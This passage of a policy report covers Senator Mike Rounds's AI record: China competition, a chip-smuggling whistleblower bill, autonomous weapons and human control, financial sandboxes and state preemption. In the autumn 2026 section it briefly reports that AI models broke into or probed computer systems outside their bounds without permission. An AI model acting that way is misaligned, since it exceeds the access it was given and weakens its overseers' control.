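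Dan Tadross of Scale AI gave the hearing's most detailed comparison of the United States and China. He judged that China led in data, the United States still led in computing power, and the two were level in algorithms. He estimated that China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labeling data for AI in the previous year, compared with less than $100 million for the United States. Scale AI's business depends on preparing data, so the company had an interest in persuading senators that the government was spending too little on it.

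By October 2025 Rounds was putting the case more bluntly. The Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025) quotes him telling a lunch meeting that America had to win the AI race "or else we're going to be speaking Chinese". He argued that the race depended on electricity as well as computing. China had more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, he said, and was adding more than 300 a year. He also predicted that AI would help run Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, by identifying incoming objects and responding faster than people could.

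Missile defense is the strongest part of Rounds's case for speed. He said American destroyers in the Red Sea sometimes had less than 12 seconds to respond to attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, which leaves a commander very little time to weigh a recommendation. His argument was looser on quantum computers that could break the codes protecting government secrets. That is a serious security problem, but it comes from a different technology, and winning the AI race would not by itself solve it.

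Rounds called China "an adversary today" but hoped it would later be only a competitor. He considered allies an American advantage and wanted to "hold them close". On 21 November 2026 he spoke on a panel about AI at the Halifax International Security Forum, a defense conference in Canada, and wrote afterwards that it was "critical that we remain ahead of our adversaries" in using the technology.

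The Trump administration had barred Pentagon officials from the forum. Rounds played down reports of new limits on military contacts with Canada, saying the limits mostly affected social events and think tanks (Gillies, 2026, *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks*). He did not expect them to change joint operations or intelligence sharing.

### Keeping chips out of China

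Rounds also wants to slow China's progress in AI. On 10 April 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act to catch people who smuggle advanced American chips into China (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025). The bill would pay whistleblowers who report illegal exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

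An informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. According to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, the bill would also protect informants from retaliation and use fines to pay for the whole program. The office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each handled deals worth more than $100 million.

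The senators modeled the program on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* credits the commission's program with helping to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. It also describes the bureau's enforcement of export controls as seriously lacking. Rewards could help because employees and middlemen often know about illegal sales long before investigators do. But an informant receives nothing unless the government collects a fine, and fines are harder to collect from a smuggling network based abroad than from an American company.

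The Senate unanimously passed Rounds's bill against chip smuggling on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds' bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. It had not become law by late November. The bill would not change the rules on which chips companies may sell to China. Rounds has praised the existing controls and called for stricter enforcement, but he has not said where the limit for legal sales should be.

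### Human control of weapons

Rounds has been less definite about how much control people should keep over weapons that use AI. At the March 2025 hearing, he asked the witnesses about three arrangements. A person "in" the loop decides whether to fire. A person "on" the loop switches the system on and lets it respond. A person "over" the loop, as Rounds used the phrase, does not take part.

Rounds said that in the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones had searched an area and attacked tanks, radar stations and other targets without a human in the loop. He compared them with ship defenses that fire on incoming missiles automatically once the crew has armed them. He presented both as things machines could do and did not say which the United States should allow.

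Tadross explained that the naval comparison is limited because older defensive systems fire when an attack meets fixed conditions. A system that learns from data would need careful testing, and its operators would have to retrain it when conditions changed. David Ferris of the AI company Cohere said the military was using AI with people in or on the loop and had not yet moved them outside it. Mitre asked whether weapons might need "kill switches". Rosen objected to removing people altogether. If machines were going to make all the choices, she asked, why not fight the war as a video game and save lives?

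Current Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Basumallik and colleagues explain that this judgment can consist of studying the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses targets by itself. The Pentagon can also waive the directive's review process when it has an urgent military need. Since the fiscal 2026 NDAA, it has had to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reason.

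In early 2026, Anthropic, an AI company with a $200 million Pentagon contract, wanted guarantees that the military would not use its Claude model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use and gave the company until 27 February to agree. The dispute put pressure on senators to take sides, and that week Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, asked senators whether the military's use of AI needed more limits.

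Angus King, a Maine independent on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, thought it did. He warned that combining AI with the government's data on taxes, health and identity could "turn us into a police state", and called the limits Anthropic wanted common sense. He also complained that Congress had done nothing because the subject was so complex. Rounds thought it was too early to decide. "We're still learning about it," he said. He wanted troops to have the tools they needed but accepted that companies had concerns, and did not know how the matter would be resolved.

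This fit his approach to AGI, which the steering committee was supposed to study before recommending guardrails. But its report was almost a year away, and Hegseth's deadline was that Friday. Rounds had also told his audience in October that some military uses of AI were "happening now". If the military is already using the technology, waiting for more research lets Pentagon officials and their contractors set the limits.

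In early March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for foreign companies suspected of spying. The label could force defense contractors to cut some ties with Anthropic. Rounds again declined to take a side, telling NOTUS for its article *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* that he would not comment on the decision until he had a full briefing. He repeated that the United States had to keep developing its AI industry. Other Republicans also avoided criticizing Hegseth directly. Rounds has not publicly settled on a rule for when a person must approve an attack.

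### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress has since begun considering more detailed rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to the committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The bill would write a policy on autonomous weapons into law, including the standard of appropriate human judgment. Basumallik and colleagues found it much more detailed than the House version, which would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. But they noted that the Senate text did not settle whether the Pentagon could still waive the rules.

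Rounds welcomed the committee's bill mainly for other reasons. In Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, he praised its provisions on offensive and defensive cyber operations, $43.7 million for National Guard construction in South Dakota, and money for the B-21 bomber, which the Air Force will base at Ellsworth in his state. The House passed its own $1.14 trillion bill on 22 July. Bullis (2026) reported in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* that the House bill had lost Democratic support over its cost and the war in Iran.

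## Rounds on research, finance, state laws and AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Rounds has also tried to pass civilian AI bills through the NDAA, with less success. In August 2024 he announced a package containing the depot and shipyard pilot and four civilian AI bills. His spokesperson said he was trying to get the civilian bills into that year's NDAA as well. According to FedScoop's *Biomedical data center, financial services reporting included in Rounds' AI bill package*, senators had cleared only one of them as an amendment.

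Most of his civilian proposals have had to go through committees, which is slower. They would support research, collect data, educate consumers or let companies experiment. None would let the government stop a company from releasing an AI model.

### Shared computing for researchers

Training a large AI model costs more than most universities can afford, so a few companies do much of the research on these models. The CREATE AI Act, which Rounds cosponsors, would give NAIRR, the shared research pool, a permanent place in the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, says NAIRR would offer software and other tools to educators as well as researchers.

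The main users would be students and researchers at universities and nonprofits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that supports the bill, expected startups and small businesses to benefit too. Cory Booker, another sponsor, said the cost of AI research had pushed too many scientists "to the sidelines" and left a few large companies to shape the field.

NAIRR already exists as a pilot. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and it was running by August 2024. A law would make the program harder for a later administration to abandon, although Congress would still have to fund it every year.

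The CREATE AI Act that Rounds and his colleagues introduced in 2023 expired in January 2025, and they did not reintroduce it in the Senate until 29 April 2026. It had not become law by 3 August, when Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one of its AI bills, the Take It Down Act, as enacted. The CREATE AI Act will expire again in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

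The bill's supporters want it for different reasons. Rounds said it would help carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan and let South Dakota's universities expand their research. He did not mention safety. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said NAIRR would pay for better testing and for the research "needed to prevent the loss of control" over very capable systems. Independent scientists need access to large amounts of computing for much of that work. If NAIRR sets aside enough capacity for safety research, the bill could help with a danger that Rounds seldom discusses.

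### Letting banks and brokers test AI

Rounds's most detailed civilian proposal is the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act. It was part of the 2024 package, and he reintroduced it in July 2025 with senators and representatives from both parties. The bill would create regulatory sandboxes, named AI Innovation Labs, where supervised firms could test AI products with some rules relaxed. These are legal arrangements, unlike the sandboxes in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which are isolated computer systems.

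Seven federal agencies would each set up a lab: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the National Credit Union Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The list comes from *Rounds Reintroduces Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*, a copy of the sponsors' announcement on the South Dakota political blog Dakota War College.

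A national bank that wanted to test an AI model for deciding who gets a loan would apply to its main regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency. A credit union would apply to the credit union agency, and a stockbroker to the SEC. The bank would have to show that the project did not endanger the financial system as a whole. It would also have to make a case based on the public interest (including consumer protection), efficiency or competitiveness. The sponsors' summary joins these three grounds with "or", so it is unclear whether a project that made the bank more competitive would also have to benefit its customers.

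If the regulator then decided that the project met the tests, the bank could run it without "burdensome regulation or expectation of enforcement actions", as quoted by FedScoop. The sponsors' announcement does not list which rules an agency could relax, which is the most important detail for the loan model. Lenders must currently tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a complex model can make those reasons hard to identify. Relaxing that rule would make the project easier for the bank, but rejected applicants would have less chance of spotting an error or discrimination.

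The main consumer-protection objection to sandboxes is that customers bear some of the risk of an experiment they may not know about, while weakening the threat of enforcement removes one reason for firms to be careful. A check on systemic risk does little to protect these customers, because a faulty loan model can harm thousands of applicants without threatening the banking system.

The sponsors answer that regulators will write better rules if they have seen the technology in use. Heinrich said guardrails should be "informed by real-life use cases". Rounds pointed out that financial firms have used AI for decades and said the labs would balance innovation with consumer protection. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and another sponsor, said the public would not get the full benefit of AI without safeguards for consumers. The sponsors' argument is strongest where a regulator watches the test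 closely and can stop it early.

Rounds has some influence over the bill's prospects as chair of the Banking Committee's subcommittee on securities, insurance and investment. On 30 July 2025 he held a hearing there on AI in the capital and insurance markets. In *Opening statement* (Rounds, 2025), he gave the hearing's title as "Guardrails and Growth" and praised Mark Warner, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, as a leader on AI policy. The bill's main House sponsor, French Hill of Arkansas, chairs the Financial Services Committee, but the bill has not become law.

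Regulators may create sandboxes without waiting for Rounds's bill. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that he was considering a "sandbox-like environment" for entrepreneurs, FedScoop reported. An agency that created its own sandbox could choose its own conditions and leave out the tests in the bill.

### Data, health care and faster science

Rounds's other civilian bills are narrower. The table draws on descriptions from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, FedScoop and Steptoe, and on the congressional record for the newest bill, the *Homestake AI Act of 2026*.

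| Bill | What it would do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE AI Act | Create a central exchange for biomedical data, run through the National Institutes of Health, its medical library and NAIRR | 2024 bill expired in January 2025 |
| Consumers LEARN AI Act | Produce a national AI literacy strategy, guidance on particular uses and a media campaign | 2024 bill expired in January 2025 |
| Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act | Make financial regulators report to Congress on AI, including gaps in their own knowledge | Cleared as a possible NDAA amendment in August 2024; the bill expired in January 2025 |
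| AI Grand Challenges Act | Have the National Science Foundation run $1 million prize competitions for AI solutions in fields such as health, energy and cybersecurity | First introduced in 2024; not law |
| Health Tech Investment Act | Set Medicare payment for certain health services that rely on algorithms | Introduced; no further action by 3 August 2026 |
| Homestake AI Act | Start an Energy Department pilot to collect and sequence biological samples | Introduced 15 July 2026 and sent to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee |

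The Health Tech Investment Act could have the most immediate effect on patients. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for a large share of American hospital care. Hospitals have less reason to buy software that reads scans if they cannot bill for using it. Reliable payment would help good tools spread, but it could also commit public money to tools that later prove of little use.

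The Homestake bill came out of the American Science Acceleration Project, an initiative that Rounds and Heinrich lead to make American science ten times faster by 2030. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of science, so the goal is more a slogan than a target. The two senators asked researchers and companies for ideas and used the responses to write legislation.

The Homestake bill would have the Energy Department collect plants, animals and microbes from unusual places, including extreme environments and sites at risk of destruction. Scientists would sequence the organisms' genomes and catalog their metabolites, the small molecules that living things make. Rounds said more data of this kind "could unlock cures" for Alzheimer's, diabetes and some cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026).

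The idea is reasonable because AI models for biology depend on the data available to train them. After an AI system found a promising molecule, any cure would need years of laboratory work and clinical trials. OpenAI and Microsoft support the bill, as do several South Dakota universities and the state's Science and Technology Authority, which runs a laboratory in the former Homestake gold mine.

### State AI laws

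In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use their budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. South Dakota's attorney general, Marty Jackley, was one of 40 attorneys general who asked congressional leaders to leave this moratorium out, and he also appealed personally to Thune and Rounds. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In *Attorney General Jackley Praises U.S. Senate For Striking State Prohibition* (2025), South Dakota Attorney General Jackley thanked both senators for "opposing this provision", which he said would have prevented states from enforcing laws on election integrity and on child pornography made with deepfakes. But in March 2026 NOTUS described Rounds as "a supporter of efforts to block states from regulating AI".

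The vote is weak evidence of what any senator thought. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that Ted Cruz and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats to remove the whole provision. After the compromise failed, even Cruz voted to remove it.

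In Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025), published the week before the vote, Rounds said the states' problem was that it had become "extremely difficult" to get anything through Congress in a reasonable time. But he added that AI's long-term development would require "a consistent policy throughout the United States".

Both descriptions of Rounds can therefore be right. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, explains that a moratorium temporarily suspends state authority without requiring a federal standard, while preemption replaces state law with federal law. A senator can reject a ten-year gap in regulation and still want Congress to write one set of rules for the country.

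Rounds himself identified the practical difficulty that if Congress cannot pass national rules, state laws may be the only ones companies have to follow. His comment to Axios left open how long states should keep that role. He also did not say what a national policy should contain. Preemption with strict federal rules would affect South Dakotans very differently from preemption with hardly any.

Rounds has not had to vote on that choice. In late 2025 Trump urged Congress to put preemption of state AI laws into the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that House Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed the idea as federal overreach. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the NDAA was not the best place for preemption, and Congress left it out.

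### Dangers from people and dangers from machines

When Rounds talks about AI's dangers, he usually means what people might do with it. At a biotechnology conference in South Dakota in late 2023, he said the country needed new capabilities "to stay ahead of the bad guys", according to The Dakota Scout's *Striking a balance*. He called regulating AI without stifling innovation a "never-ending battle". His warnings about China are also about who has the technology.

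In his August 2024 handout for South Dakota legislators, Rounds called AI "simply another tool created by humans" and did not describe any specific risks. That description fits a program that sorts medical records, but it is less helpful for systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because researchers who worry about loss of control fear that such a system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

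His 2025 interview with EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, had a similar emphasis. EqualAI's *Sen. Rounds' 2025 Message* lists health care, American leadership and AI literacy among the subjects, and quotes him as saying, "AI is real, it's here, it's not going away." He said much the same to NOTUS in March 2026. If AI is coming regardless, the sensible policy is to get good at using it, and proposals to slow it down look futile.

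Rounds has come closest to discussing autonomous machines when talking about weapons. On 11 March 2026, days after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, he and Warner announced plans for a bill creating a commission on federal AI policy. Rundle (2026), in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*, reported that Warner called some of the questions "almost existential". Rounds said rapid progress had raised questions about whether it is moral or legal to build weapons that can act on their own. "These are issues that we really want to get right from beginning to end", he said.

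Warner compared the proposed panel to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2019 to study the country's cyber defenses. By 2024 the government had carried out or started on more than three-quarters of the commission's 82 recommendations. That is a good record for a commission, although the figure slipped in 2025 when the Trump administration reversed some of the work. But the process took years, and an AI commission would be studying a technology that changes considerably within a year.

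Rounds has mostly supported safeguards such as expert study, public education, supervised tests and, in the military, guardrails that a Pentagon committee would recommend. He does not discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in his briefing for legislators or his reported remarks on civilian AI. He did take very advanced AI seriously in his 2025 bill on AGI, but mainly as something for the Pentagon to adopt or defend against.

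### The frontier-model debate of autumn 2026

Loss of control over AI became a major subject in Washington in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

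Thune, the majority leader, helped lead the response. He told Axios that guardrails on the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). He was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

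A bargain like this could have given Rounds the consistent national policy he wanted, but the power to block a model goes well beyond anything in his own civilian bills. He played no visible part in the negotiations.

Bernie Sanders went much further than Thune. On 23 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make America lose its lead over China (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Rounds had made a similar argument about military AI since 2025. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", but Thune told Axios that the threats were real and that the president was "not really dug in"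 against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord that relied on internal controls and outside auditors instead of new law. Three days later Rounds appeared with two Anthropic representatives at South Dakota Mines, a university in Rapid City. Audience members asked about privacy, accountability and the safety of increasingly powerful systems. KOTA Radio's *AI Experts and Senator Rounds Highlight Opportunities, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the Anthropic representatives said human oversight remained essential, particularly in military applications and scientific research.

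Rounds encouraged further investment in AI and said it could speed up progress in medicine and manufacturing. He also stressed that the industry had to keep the public's trust and that students still needed to learn critical thinking. The station's short report on the two-hour event does not mention a slowdown or the Senate draft, but it could hardly have covered everything. His reported remarks were very similar to what he had been saying for three years, even though the company appearing with him had just called for a slower pace.

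By then the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that the parties had not reached agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators had also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

The Congress elected in November may be more eager to act. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected many members to want heavy regulation but noted that Trump could veto it. Londono hoped the result would be limited rules with a light touch, a phrase Rounds had used for the Senate roadmap in 2024.
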